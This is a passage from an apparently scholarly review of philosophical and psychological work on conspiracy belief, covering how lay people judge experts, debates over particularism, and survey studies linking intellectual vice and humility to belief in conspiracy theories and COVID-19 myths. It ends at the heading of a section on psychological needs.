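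Oliver can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the engineers are reliable or honest. If he distrusts them enough, their denials should hardly change his belief, as the Bayes' theorem calculations showed. So his fault, if he has one, lies in how he decided whom to trust.

### How a novice picks out the expert

Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone with extensive knowledge of a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. A novice cannot test for this directly without having the same knowledge. Goldman proposed that a novice choosing between two rival experts look for indirect signs, such as how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, whether either stands to gain from a particular answer, and how often each has been right before.

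In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, Harris (2024) finds problems with all of these signs. In a debate with a flat-Earther, for instance, a scientist has a limited number of well-known arguments, which her opponent can prepare for. He can use any number of bad arguments, some of which she will never have heard, so he may look like the better debater. Bogus institutions hand out credentials. Conspiracy theorists accuse experts of having financial motives, so a novice who looks for hidden interests will find allegations on both sides. Past success is a good way to judge weather forecasters, but it is less help with historians, who make few predictions.

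The number of experts who agree is a better sign of who is right, provided they did not all copy their opinion from one another. Counting experts also helps with a hard case described in *Misplaced trust in expertise*. Among the people who promoted false beliefs about COVID-19 were Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines. A lay person who believed them was deferring to scientists with better credentials than most of their critics. He was wrong to trust a few eminent dissenters over nearly everyone else in the field, but that is a different mistake from despising expertise.

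Checking credentials more carefully would not always help. *Identifying fake experts* reports that, in fact-checked misinformation about climate change and COVID-19, a source's apparent expertise depended more on the content and how it was presented than on credentials alone. The misinformation often quoted real experts selectively or relied on people speaking outside their own field.

### Why displays of open-mindedness mislead

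David Matheson, another philosopher, suggests that novices should consider whether a supposed expert takes opposing views seriously and admits past mistakes. This seems sensible because someone who does neither is unlikely to correct their errors. But Harris argues that this test will often lead people to trust the wrong person. Promoters of conspiracy theories invite their critics to debate, say that they take nothing for granted and tell their audience to think for themselves. Scientists often refuse such debates and ask the public to trust the science, so they seem arrogant to onlookers, while the promoters seem open-minded.

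These displays are poor evidence of how the promoters think. Harris cites research in which believers in conspiracy theories claimed to be free thinkers but used other people's advice much as everyone else did. Levy coined the term "intellectual virtue signalling" for such displays, by analogy with moral virtue signalling.

Harris doubts that experts could solve the problem by displaying more of these virtues themselves. If they published raw data and told people to draw their own conclusions, the public might like them better but would lose the interpretation that makes experts useful. A biologist who insisted on repeating every earlier experiment would be independent but would discover very little. Harris suggests that some closed-mindedness and arrogance among individual scientists helps science, because it keeps them thoroughly studying a limited range of reasonable ideas. This complicates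 obstructivism, since a trait that impedes one scientist's knowledge may help the whole field gain it.

Matheson's defenders can reply that real open-mindedness does not require listening to every absurd proposal. Harris agrees that this may be true, but points out that most people judge speakers by a simpler idea of open-mindedness. Someone who trusts a podcaster for seeming humble and curious may therefore be misled even though they are looking for the qualities that virtue epistemologists admire.

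### Experts on what?

Tsapos asks who the experts are whom conspiracy theorists supposedly reject. Some are experts on a particular fact, such as a ballistics specialist who can say where a bullet came from. Others are experts on a whole event, such as a historian of the Kennedy assassination. A third kind would know about conspiracy theories in general and could say which ones are likely to be true. Tsapos thinks nobody has yet identified any such experts, and no institution accredits them.

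Conspiracy theorists reject specialists whose findings are inconvenient, but Tsapos argues that most people do this. Showing that conspiracy theorists have a special aversion to expertise would require evidence that they reject experts consistently and on all sorts of subjects. She knows of no study that shows this, and cites some evidence that conspiracy theorists readily quote experts who agree with them.

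She also asks what "expert" means. On the reputational account, experts are whoever society regards as experts, so rejecting them need not lead anyone away from the truth. On the realist account, which she prefers, experts know more than other people and know a substantial amount. Rejecting experts in this sense would be a reason for concern, but someone would first have to identify them.

To see how people should respond to experts, Tsapos uses Laputa, a program that simulates people who inquire, exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In one simulation, three agents begin with a confidence of 0.5 in a claim p and receive messages supporting it from a sender whom each trusts to a different degree. After a few steps, the agent with a trust of 0.9 believes p, the agent with a trust of 0.5 remains undecided and the agent with a trust of 0.2 believes that p is false.

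This result follows almost directly from the settings. If we simplify trust to a fixed probability that a message is right, trust of 0.2 means the sender is usually wrong, so each message in favour of p counts against it. One message lowers the agent's confidence from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 0.06. The simulation shows how strongly trust affects what people learn from an expert, but not how much trust the expert deserves.

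Tsapos also tests whether a diverse community could investigate conspiracy theories by talking freely. Dentith has proposed something similar, with accredited specialists working alongside interested lay people. Tsapos gave every simulated agent an inquiry accuracy of 0.5, so that their own investigations were no better than coin tosses, and let most other settings vary at random. Over a run of 10,000 steps, the agents soon split into opposing camps, and their average confidence in the true answer did not increase.

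She takes this to confirm the Zollman effect, named after Kevin Zollman, who found that groups sometimes do worse when their members communicate more. In a densely connected group, one misleading result can reach everyone before anyone has tested the alternatives. However, her simulation is a weak test because its agents' inquiries are no better than chance, so no pattern of communication could produce knowledge. A proper test would give the agents some ability to discover the truth and compare dense networks with sparse ones.

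Tsapos concludes that we should worry about people rejecting genuine experts, but cannot say how urgent the worry is until someone identifies the experts on conspiracy theories in general. This answers sweeping claims that conspiracy theorists hate expertise well. It is a weaker defence of Oliver, because his theory depends on a particular claim about how two buildings fell, and there are experts on that subject. Her argument is stronger when a theory goes beyond what specialists know. For example, a virologist may be able to say whether a virus came from a laboratory, but she has no special knowledge of whether officials lied about it.

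### Opposition to authority as the mark of a conspiracy theory

Some philosophers include the rejection of experts in the definition of a conspiracy theory. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, defines conspiracy theories as theories that allege a conspiracy and conflict with the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning people with the appropriate credentials and positions, whether or not they are reliable. Politicians do not count merely because they have power, so Harris can call Donald Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election a conspiracy theory, even though Trump was president when he made it.

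On this definition, a theory can become a conspiracy theory or cease to be one as expert opinion changes. The allegation that Russian hackers had entered the American power grid through a utility in Vermont was not a conspiracy theory when it was first reported, but it became one when the authorities changed their minds. The minimal definition used so far does not have this effect, because it does not mention experts.

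Thorpe and Kallestrup go further and define conspiracy theories as theories undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, people who are better placed to know. On this definition, every conspiracy theory has something wrong with it, whereas Harris still has to show that opposing people with credentials usually leads to error.

He does so with an argument from history. Nearly all the theories that meet his definition have been false, so a new one is probably false too. People tend to remember the famous cases and forget the many trivial ones. When a cargo ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, some people linked it to Hillary Clinton. Followers of QAnon saw a hidden message in the 17 flags behind Trump at his farewell address, and speculated that Joe Biden was a clone, a hologram or the actor James Woods. Most of these theories must be false because they contradict one another.

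This argument supports a low starting probability, which strong evidence can still overcome. If 5 in every 1,000 such theories prove true, a new one starts at 0.005. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false would raise that to about one in three. One might object that silly stories about flags should not count against a carefully researched allegation. Harris replies that nobody can tell the two apart without looking more closely. That is true, but a brief look is often enough, and after that the record of the silly theories matters much less.

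*Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) raises a different objection, that opposing an official account is irrational only if that account is better supported. The paper describes cases in which it is not. It also argues that people can fabricate the appearance of official backing, and that these "epistemic forgeries" mislead experts as well as lay people. It concludes that we should judge official accounts one by one too.

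Harris's definition allows for this problem because credentials do not guarantee reliability, and he accepts that authorities have been unreliable in some places, such as the Soviet Union. But he points out that we usually know this from historians, who are themselves epistemic authorities. He also thinks flawed authorities can be useful guides to what not to believe. Nutrition scientists often change their advice, for example, but a diet they all reject is still probably a bad one.

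The fact that a consensus can be forged is no reason to reject a particular one, just as the existence of forged banknotes is no reason to refuse a particular note. But we should not judge someone gullible for being deceived by a forged consensus, or arrogant for rejecting one after finding specific signs of forgery.

### Judging theories one by one or as a class

Particularists and generalists disagree about how much such general considerations should count. Particularists such as Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, hold that only the evidence for and against each theory matters. Harris separates two claims that particularists often make together. He accepts weak particularism, the view that the assessment of a theory should depend on the evidence bearing on it. He rejects strong particularism, which adds that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class,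 because their poor record is such evidence. The two sides are therefore closer than their names suggest. Barker, in *Contrarian Conspiracy Theories and Higher-Order Evidence*, likewise denies that belief in a conspiracy theory is always irrational, but argues that believing a contrarian one is irrational, other things being equal. Boudry and Napolitano now want to abandon the distinction between particularism and generalism because they think it conflates separate debates.

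Judging a theory is different from judging the people who believe it. Harris uses the example of belief in God. A philosopher might find the arguments for God's existence convincing and still think that most believers hold their faith for bad reasons. A believer's rationality depends on the evidence he has.

Noordhof (2025) argues in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* that there is something wrong, by default, with believing certain kinds of conspiracy theory, including those that contradict a well-supported official account. But this applies only to believers who are at least dimly aware of the feature that makes the theory one of these kinds. His example is a patient whose trusted medical practitioner tells him that vaccines are harmful and that governments are hiding it. The patient has arguably done nothing wrong, since he had reason to trust the practitioner. Generalism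 about conspiracy theories therefore does not imply that their believers have a vice. Particularism, which judges each theory separately, still allows that some people may reject good evidence because they are arrogant.

### Pigden's reply to Cassam

Pigden argues against the claim that conspiracy theorists are epistemically vicious. He begins from a test similar to Driver's, under which a trait is an epistemic virtue if it leads people to discover important truths and avoid harmful falsehoods, and a vice if it does the opposite. Whether a trait is a virtue therefore depends on a person's role, circumstances and aims. Strong suspicion of officials might be useful to an investigative reporter but harmful to a patient choosing a treatment.

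Pigden then considers theories that accuse Western government agencies, where his opponents might expect to have the strongest case. Many of these theories are now known to be true, so he concludes that being a conspiracy theorist is not necessarily, or even usually, a vice. He also argues that a policy of disbelieving all conspiracy theories would be "intellectually suicidal", and therefore vicious by his own test, because it would keep people from learning about real conspiracies.

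The last step succeeds against blanket scepticism, but Harris only recommends starting with a low probability and allowing evidence to raise it. The claim about Western governments is weaker. To judge whether a suspicious disposition leads to truth, we need to know how many false theories it leads people to accept, as well as how many theories proved true. Pigden counts any theory that alleges a conspiracy, while Harris counts only those that contradict the experts, which partly explains why their totals differ.

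The US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data on Americans on a large scale, but Harris notes that people regarded this as a conspiracy theory until Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. The people best placed to know worked for the agency, and outsiders could not inspect its systems, so someone who discounted an official denial was not rejecting independent experts. They might also have had good grounds for suspicion, such as the government's earlier surveillance of civil rights leaders. Under Pigden's test, their suspicion was a virtue because it led them to an important truth. Cassam's test depends on whether they had such grounds or simply disliked the government.

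By contrast, the theory that doctors are hiding a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella has not held up. Andrew Wakefield suggested such a link in a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*. The journal has since retracted the paper, and the medical profession has widely condemned him. Researchers in many countries can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children without needing permission from any single body, so a cover-up would require the cooperation of a great many people who do not work together. The suspicion that served the NSA's critic well would lead a parent to a false and harmful belief in this case.

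Pigden can accept both verdicts, since he says that the same trait may be a virtue in one setting and a vice in another. But if we can judge the trait only after learning whether the theory was true, our judgment doesn't explain why anyone believed it. It is more useful for believers to ask whether the people who reject the theory are able to check it and are independent of the alleged plot. Lay people can often answer that without scientific training. The answer can change with time. A parent who believed Wakefield in 1998 was trusting a reputable journal, but a parent who believes him now has to dismiss that journal and most of the medical profession.

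### Doing one's own research

Many conspiracy theorists would say they trust neither side and look at the evidence for themselves. Levy takes this claim seriously and thinks it helps explain how they go wrong. A lay person who reads competing accounts of melting steel lacks the knowledge to tell which is better, so even careful work can lead him to a false belief. If he reaches a true belief, it may still not be knowledge, because he cannot answer the objections he has read. Cassam treats failure to engage with the evidence as a vice, but Levy thinks he underestimates how much expertise that engagement takes.

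Levy still wants people to read. He recommends "shallow research", which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. Someone who encounters David Irving's denial of the Holocaust, for example, can read the historian Richard Evans's book about Irving without having to search the German federal archives. Deeper research is worthwhile if she wants to understand a subject, but Levy advises her to do it dogmatically, giving little weight to anything that seems to refute the experts. This dogmatism resembles the pupil's refusal to believe an apparent proof that 1 equals 2, so it may not be the vice it sounds like.

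Levy also claims that self-reliance does no better than deference even when the authorities are unreliable. The NSA case, taken alone, is a counterexample, because people who discounted the official denials came closer to the truth. His claim is more plausible when applied across many questions, since a layperson who trusts his own research whenever he suspects the authorities will usually be wrong.

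Some people who reject experts work hard at their research. Levy cites studies of the conspiracy forum on Reddit, whose members spend much of their time there discussing what counts as evidence and pride themselves on being selective. *Pathways to conspiracy* (Klein, Clutton and Dunn, 2019) compared people who later joined this forum with other Reddit users. The future members already differed in the language they used and the forums they visited, which suggests they chose communities that matched their interests. *Topic Modeling Reveals Distinct Interests within an Online Conspiracy Forum* (Klein, Clutton and Polito, 2018) studied nearly eight years of comments and found that the forum's members were not all drawn by the same concerns. These studies cover people who post online, who are probably more active than the average believer.

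The clearest example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when sceptics used standard methods of data analysis to argue against public health measures (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Viral Visualizations*). According to Levy's summary of the study, some groups encouraged members to analyse county-by-county figures on masks and infections, and held tutorials on how to do it. Some also banned links to outside interpretations of the data.

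These groups were not lazy or indifferent to evidence, so if a vice explains their beliefs, it must be a different one, such as overconfidence in their ability to interpret figures. Raw data can easily mislead an amateur. If counties tend to require masks when infections are already rising, those with mask rules may have more cases than those without, even if masks work. An epidemiologist would expect this problem and try to correct for it, but a group that excludes outside interpretations makes it harder for anyone to point out the mistake.

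## What surveys of intellectual vice have found

The Reddit users and mask sceptics show how some believers do their research, but not whether believers in general have worse intellectual habits than other people. To find out, several philosophers have surveyed people about both their habits and their beliefs.

### Humility and belief in five conspiracy theories

Meyer recruited 1,357 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded 382 who failed an attention check. The remaining 975 rated five conspiracy theories on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Of these, 18% rated as probably or definitely true the theory that US officials planned the attacks of 11 September to start a war in the Middle East, and 16% accepted a theory that the billionaire George Soros was plotting to control the American government and media.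 More than a third accepted at least one of the five.

Meyer measured intellectual vice indirectly, treating low scores on an intellectual humility questionnaire as a sign of it. The questionnaire comes from *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (2017) and has 23 items in four groups, which cover open-mindedness ("I don't take people seriously if they're very different from me", scored in reverse), modesty ("I like to be the smartest person in the room", also reversed), engagement with unfamiliar ideas, and corrigibility ("I appreciate being corrected when I make a mistake"). Meyer and Mark Alfano later repeated the survey with 998 new participants and reported both rounds in a chapter of *Social Virtue Epistemology*, edited by Alfano, Klein and de Ridder (2022).

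In both rounds, less humble people believed more conspiracy theories. Meyer and Alfano express the strength of this link as the share of the variation in belief that humility explains, on a scale from 0% (no help in guessing how strongly someone believes) to 100% (a perfect guess). In the first round, age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics, religion and news sources together explained 22%, and adding humility raised this by 7 percentage points. In the second round, the same factors explained 26%, and humility added 11 points.

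Humility predicted belief better than politics or religion did. In the second round, a difference of one standard deviation in humility (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with a difference of 0.37 standard deviations in conspiracy belief. The figures were 0.16 for political affiliation, with Republicans believing more, and 0.19 for religion. Education beyond high school made little difference. In the combined sample, 46% of the less humble half had bachelor's degrees, compared with 37% of the more humble half.

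The differences in belief were modest. On the five-point scale, where 2 means "probably false", the less humble half rated the theories 2.27 on average and the humbler half 1.77. Most people in both halves therefore doubted the theories.

Corrigibility, the trait on the scale most relevant to why people resist correction, was one of the weakest predictors. When Meyer and Alfano tested each trait separately, open-mindedness added 9 points in the first round and 14 in the second, but corrigibility added only 1 and 3. When they entered all four traits together, people who said they appreciated correction believed slightly more conspiracy theories than others who were equally open-minded, modest and engaged. The researchers attribute reversals like this to overlap between the four traits, which is plausible. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that people hold on to conspiracy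 theories because they dislike being corrected.

### The Epistemic Vice Scale

In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021) developed a survey to measure intellectual vice directly. They wrote statements for five vices from the philosophical literature, which were closed-mindedness, sloppiness, obstinacy, apathy, and diffidence. By diffidence they meant avoiding embarrassment even when that means not learning something. They asked experts and lay people to check the statements, then gave 799 people on Mechanical Turk the best 40. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to go together, and kept ten statements.

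The ten statements formed two groups, not five. Four measure indifference to truth, for example "I am not particularly curious to learn new things". The other six measure rigidity, which the researchers describe as insensitivity to evidence once a person has made up their mind. Examples are "It's more important to have a stable worldview than to be open-minded" and "I often have strong opinions about issues I don't know much about".

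Meyer and colleagues gave the scale to another 998 people, along with the same five conspiracy theories and ten other questionnaires. Political affiliation alone explained 11% of the variation in conspiracy belief, and adding the vice scale brought the total to 49%. Dogmatism, measured with an older questionnaire, explained 27% alone and 48% with the vice scale. Education had almost no effect once they accounted for the other measures.

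In *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation* (2021), the same three researchers studied belief in ten medical myths that the World Health Organization had tried to correct. The 998 participants answered in May 2020 and seem to be the same people as in the other paper, because the demographic figures match exactly. Among them, 23% thought that anyone who could hold their breath for ten seconds without coughing was free of the virus, and 13% thought that drinking methanol, ethanol or bleach prevented infection. Scores on the vice scale correlated with belief in the myths at 0.76, which is exceptionally high for research of this kind. Political affiliation's correlation with belief in the myths was less than a third as large. The researchers did not expect people with more formal education to believe more of the myths, as they did, and could not explain the result.

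For each survey, the table shows how much of the variation in conspiracy belief was explained by other factors, and how much more was explained by the humility or vice scale.

| Survey and belief | Explained by other factors | Added by the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Humility scale, first round: conspiracy theories | 22% (demographics, politics, religion, news sources) | 7 points |
| Humility scale, second round: conspiracy theories | 26% (the same factors) | 11 points |
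| Epistemic Vice Scale: conspiracy theories | 26% (demographics without politics or religion) | 25 points |
| Epistemic Vice Scale: conspiracy theories | 59% (demographics, politics, religion and all other questionnaires) | 3 points |
| Epistemic Vice Scale: COVID-19 myths | 37% (demographics, politics, religion) | 26 points |
| Epistemic Vice Scale: COVID-19 myths | 58% (demographics, politics, religion and nine other questionnaires) | 9 points |

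The 25 points and the 3 points in the middle rows come from the same people and the same answers. Several of the other questionnaires measure traits close to rigidity, such as dogmatism and faith in intuition. If dogmatism and rigidity both predict a belief, this method counts the overlap toward whichever measure the researchers enter first, and they entered the vice scale last. The 3 points are therefore what the scale predicts beyond the other measures. The scale adds little new information about conspiracy belief, but vice may still be important, since many philosophers would call dogmatism a vice too.

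### People who agree with everything

A more serious problem is that answering habits may have distorted the large figures for the Epistemic Vice Scale. Half of the 40 original statements described vices, and half described virtues, such as "I want to understand things". If the answers had reflected character alone, people who agreed with a vice statement would have disagreed with the matching virtue statement. Instead, the answers grouped almost entirely by whether a statement described a vice or a virtue. The vice statements correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.64, but the virtue statements, scored in reverse, at only 0.22. Meyer and colleagues concluded that answering habits were distorting the results, and they kept only the vice statements.

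That decision probably inflated the results. Some people agree with most survey statements, perhaps because they are in a hurry. On a questionnaire that mixes both kinds of statement, their answers cancel out and they score near the middle. On the Epistemic Vice Scale, they score high on vice. They also appear to believe most of the five conspiracy theories, because agreeing with a theory counts as believing it. Someone who clicked "agree" throughout would therefore strengthen the link between vice and conspiracy belief without having either. The researchers also chose the vice statements partly because they correlated better with conspiracy belief, so a strong correlation in the second sample is less impressive than it looks.

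A few people who agree with nearly every item can greatly inflate the correlation between vice and belief. Suppose the two are unrelated among 920 people, who average 2 on both five-point scales with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding 80 people who agree with nearly everything, and so average 4.5 on both, raises the correlation for all 1,000 from zero to about 0.5.

Some of the results are consistent with careless answering, though there is no proof that it happened. Of the 78 people in the COVID-19 survey with average vice scores above 4, 80% were in the group that accepted the most myths. The researchers took the high agreement with two true statements, about 90% for each, as a sign that people were answering carefully, but someone who agreed with everything would have agreed with those too. The conspiracy questionnaire included a false control statement, that the United States gained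 independence in 1912. The average answer was close to "probably false", but the answers varied so widely that some people must have called it true. The correlation between vice and belief in the myths also fell from 0.76 to 0.48 among the 288 participants without a bachelor's degree. Careless participants who also exaggerated their education could have produced both that difference and the odd finding that educated people believed more myths.

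The true correlation between intellectual vice and conspiracy belief probably lies between 0.22 and 0.64, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which raises the correlation for vice statements and lowers it for virtue statements. The humility questionnaire mixes both kinds of statement, so its figures of 7 and 11 points are easier to trust.

### What the larger reviews found

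Reviews that combine many studies suggest an even weaker link. Bowes and Fazio (2024), in *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, pooled 27 papers with 33,814 participants. Intellectual humility had a correlation of −0.15 with belief in misinformation, including conspiracy theories, fake news and pseudoscience, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with below-average humility believe more misinformation than average, compared with 45% of people with above-average humility.

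The link was stronger when researchers asked how people treated others and reacted to challenges, as well as whether they were willing to revise their opinions. Humility was also more closely related to behaviour, such as checking a claim or taking precautions against COVID-19, with a correlation of 0.30.

Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), in *The Conspiratorial Mind*, reviewed a wide range of traits and motives across 170 studies with 158,473 participants. Three groups of traits were most strongly linked to conspiracy belief: a tendency to perceive danger and threat, a reliance on intuition together with odd beliefs and experiences, and "being antagonistic and acting superior", which sounds much like arrogance. An earlier study of 1,927 people, led by Shauna Bowes and reported by Dolan (2021) in *Entitled people with low humility and low inquisitiveness*, similarly found that people prone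 to conspiracy theories tended to be more narcissistic and antagonistic, and less humble and inquisitive.

Nearly every trait studied seems to be linked to conspiracy belief. Bowes told PsyPost, in *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?*, that about 90% of the 52 variables in the 2023 review predicted it. It is therefore unsurprising when a new measure of vice does too, and the size of the link matters more than its existence. Bowes and colleagues also reproduce the results of a 2022 review by Lukasz Stasielowicz, in which conspiracy belief correlated with narcissism at 0.28, paranoia at 0.34 and cognitive ability at −0.13. Conscientiousness and openness to experience, which sound like intellectual virtues, had correlations close to zero.

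These studies suggest that the intellectual vices that questionnaires can measure explain between about 2% and 11% of the variation in how strongly people believe conspiracy theories. Many personality traits explain about as much. The remaining variation has other sources, including traits the questionnaires miss and measurement error.

### Vices hidden from their owners

Self-report surveys may miss the people who interest vice epistemologists. Cassam calls a vice "stealthy" if having it makes it harder to notice in oneself. Arrogance is an example, if Tanesini is right that some arrogant people sincerely deny feeling superior. Humble people may also be reluctant to call themselves humble.

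Meyer argues that the survey results show that intellectual vices are not fully stealthy, because if people knew nothing about their own vices, their answers could not predict what they believe. This is fair, but it shows only that some people know. If 300 people in a sample of 1,000 were arrogant and 100 of them admitted it, researchers would still find a link between arrogance and conspiracy belief, but they would count the other 200 as humble.

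Oliver would do very well on the Epistemic Vice Scale. He would deny being indifferent to truth, because he enjoys learning about 11 September and wants to understand what happened. He would also deny having strong opinions about things he knows little about, because he thinks he knows a lot about the attacks. Someone who admits he is not very curious would get a worse score. After controlling for the other measures, indifference predicted belief in COVID-19 myths about twice as strongly as rigidity did. The scale may therefore be better at identifying people who never look into a claim than people who look into it badly.

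Studies comparing people's ratings of their own humility with how others see them have had mixed results. Alfano's team found that self-ratings agreed to some extent with ratings by people who knew the participants, but had only 107 such informants. Another group, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found only a weak relationship between the two kinds of rating, which could have been due to chance. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* scored how humbly people behaved in a group discussion and compared the scores with four parts of a humility questionnaire. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.05, so the questionnaire barely predicted behaviour. One discussion is a small sample of anyone's conduct, but a measure of character should still predict it better than this.

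Colin Klein, who co-wrote the studies of Reddit's conspiracy forum, raises a related puzzle in a comment on Meyer and Alfano's chapter. Participants who believed conspiracy theories described themselves as less open-minded and less engaged, but people on conspiracy forums constantly call themselves open-minded seekers of truth. Klein suggests that the forum members are performing for one another, and that boasting about being open-minded is a poor way to become so.

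Meyer and Alfano reply that the questionnaire must be measuring people's real traits, because believers' answers differ from how conspiracy theorists present themselves. But the believers surveyed and the conspiracy theorists may be different people. Someone who ticks "probably true" beside a theory about Soros in a paid survey may never have heard of it before, let alone joined a forum. If so, the surveys are better evidence about casual believers than about committed ones like Oliver, whose minds are harder to change.

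Meyer and colleagues reasonably expect that respondents' embarrassment and poor self-knowledge make the link between vice and conspiracy belief look weaker than it is. But the habit of agreeing with everything makes the link look stronger, and nobody can tell from these surveys which effect is larger.

### Which came first

Even an accurate correlation would not show that vice causes conspiracy belief. Meyer and Alfano admit this but think it more plausible that vice leads to belief than the reverse, because the questionnaires measure lasting traits. A study they cite elsewhere found that humility scores were stable over five months. But the surveys in Australia and New Zealand found that conspiracy beliefs also change slowly, so stability does not show which came first.

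Klein explains how conspiracy belief could produce the vices. Someone who becomes convinced that powerful people are distorting the evidence may feel superior for having noticed, and may lose interest in reading more because he expects it all to be lies. These vices might then make him more receptive to the next theory. Repeated surveys of the same people could help separate these effects by showing whether changes in humility come before or after changes in belief.

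The choice of theories matters too. Cassam notes in another comment that several of the five theories are antisemitic or racist, including the ones about Soros and about Jews driving the invasion of Iraq. Someone who dislikes Jews might accept them for that reason, however carefully he thinks about other subjects. Meyer and Alfano agree that the question is fair and suggest testing the link between vice and conspiracy belief with invented theories that have no such content. A list with more accusations against Republicans would also presumably attract more Democrats, so the finding that vice matters more than party may not hold for other lists.

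### Plausible and implausible theories

Like the overconfidence studies, these surveys cannot separate a tendency to believe conspiracy theories from a readiness to believe falsehoods, because all five theories they ask about are poorly supported. Research on cognitive style, meaning whether people tend to think analytically or trust their intuition, has the same problem. Many studies have linked conspiracy belief to less analytical thinking. In *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, Roland Imhoff and Tisa Bertlich argue that the link may exist only because researchers nearly always ask about implausible theories.

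In the first of two experiments from Imhoff's laboratory in Germany, researchers invented conspiracy theories and had one group rate their plausibility. A different group then said which ones they believed. People who did worse on a test of reflection, or who found meaningless but profound-sounding sentences impressive, were more likely to accept the implausible theories. Neither trait was related to accepting the plausible ones.

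The plausible theories might have differed from the others in ways besides plausibility, so the second experiment used the same theory in both conditions. Participants read about an event with several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy. Over three rounds, some then received new evidence for the conspiracy, and others received new evidence for a different explanation. Finding meaningless sentences profound predicted belief in the conspiracy only when the evidence supported a different explanation.

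This also suggests that poor reasoners in these experiments had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. If they had been agreeing with everything, they would have accepted more of the plausible theories as well.

Imhoff and Bertlich's argument is a problem for the view that a lack of reflection draws people to conspiracy theories in particular. It is less of a problem for Cassam, because if vices make people handle evidence badly, they should lead people to believe poorly supported theories and not well-supported ones. But vice would then explain conspiracy belief only in the way it explains belief in fake news or miracle cures. Meyer and Alfano's results fit this, since people who accepted conspiracy theories also tended to find fake news articles credible, with a correlation of 0.6. To find out whether vice has any special connection with conspiracy theories, researchers would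 have to include plausible ones in their surveys.

### Do believers accept contradictory theories?

In 2012, Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported that people who thought it more likely that Princess Diana was murdered also thought it more likely that she had faked her own death. Many writers took this well-known finding to mean that conspiracy theorists believe both claims and will accept any story that contradicts the official account, which would be a much worse fault than a lack of humility.

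In 2023, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues argued that the correlation comes largely from people who reject both theories. Suppose 80 of 100 people rate each theory 1 out of 5. Ten others rate the murder 5 and the faked death 2, and the last ten do the opposite. Nobody believes both theories, but the correlation between the ratings is about 0.38, because most people who give one theory a low rating also give the other a low rating.

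A believer can consider two incompatible theories possible without contradiction. A detective can suspect both the butler and the gardener of a murder that only one person committed. Someone who distrusts the official account of Diana's death may likewise be unsure what happened instead. His ratings would be inconsistent only if he gave both theories a high probability, such as 80% each.

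## Psychological explanations: needs, mistrust and identity

Surveys of intellectual vice leave most of the variation in conspiracy belief unexplained. Psychologists have proposed other sources, which can be compared using an invented believer, Dana. She thinks that doctors are hiding a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Three weeks after her son had the vaccine, he stopped using the few words he knew. The factory where she worked closed the same spring. Years earlier, a hospital had concealed a mistake in her father's treatment, and when she told her own doctor about her son, he cut her off. Any of these facts might explain her belief, and none is a fault in her character.

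### Needs for understanding, safety and standing

The research review *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) argues that conspiracy theories attract people by promising to meet their needs. These needs are epistemic (understanding and certainty), existential (safety and control) and social (a good opinion of oneself and one's group). On this view, the theory appeals to Dana because it explains something that seemed to have no cause, identifies people to guard against, and implies that she did not fail her son.

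In surveys, anxious and powerless people tend to believe more conspiracy theories, as do people with low incomes and people whose side has lost a political contest. In some experiments, belief rose when researchers made participants feel unable to control events, and fell when they strengthened participants' sense of control.

The table compares some of the correlations that Bowes and colleagues found in 2023 with average figures from *Reasons to Believe*, a review by Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) that pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of their theory.

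| Need | Correlations with conspiracy belief in Bowes and colleagues | Average in Biddlestone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Discomfort with ambiguity 0.25; wanting a definite answer 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Safety and control | Seeing the world as dangerous 0.39; sense of threat 0.34; powerlessness 0.28; low sense of control 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Standing | Narcissism about one's group 0.34; narcissism about oneself 0.22; wanting to be unique 0.16; low self-esteem 0.09 | 0.16 |

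The average correlations are small. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in belief, about as much as dogmatism does in the 2023 review (0.14). On average, then, unmet needs do not predict conspiracy belief much better than dogmatism does.

The figures for danger and threat are larger but harder to interpret. People who think the world is full of others who would harm them already accept part of most conspiracy theories, so the correlation may partly reflect the same belief measured twice. Belief can also change how threatened people feel. In studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, Biddlestone and colleagues found almost no link between perceived outside threats and conspiracy belief (0.02, against 0.20 in other studies). One likely reason is that some believers thought the pandemic was a hoax and so had little reason to fear it.

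Biddlestone and colleagues also found that feeling a lack of control over society and politics was associated with conspiracy belief, while feeling a lack of control over one's own life was barely associated with it (0.04, which could be chance). If so, losing her job would affect Dana's belief mainly by convincing her that people like her have no say in society or politics.

Experiments, the best evidence that unmet needs cause conspiracy belief, found effects only about half as strong as the links in surveys. The experimental effect for social needs was too weak to rule out chance. Results also varied so much that a future study of any of the three needs could plausibly find a link in either direction.

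### Do the beliefs meet the needs?

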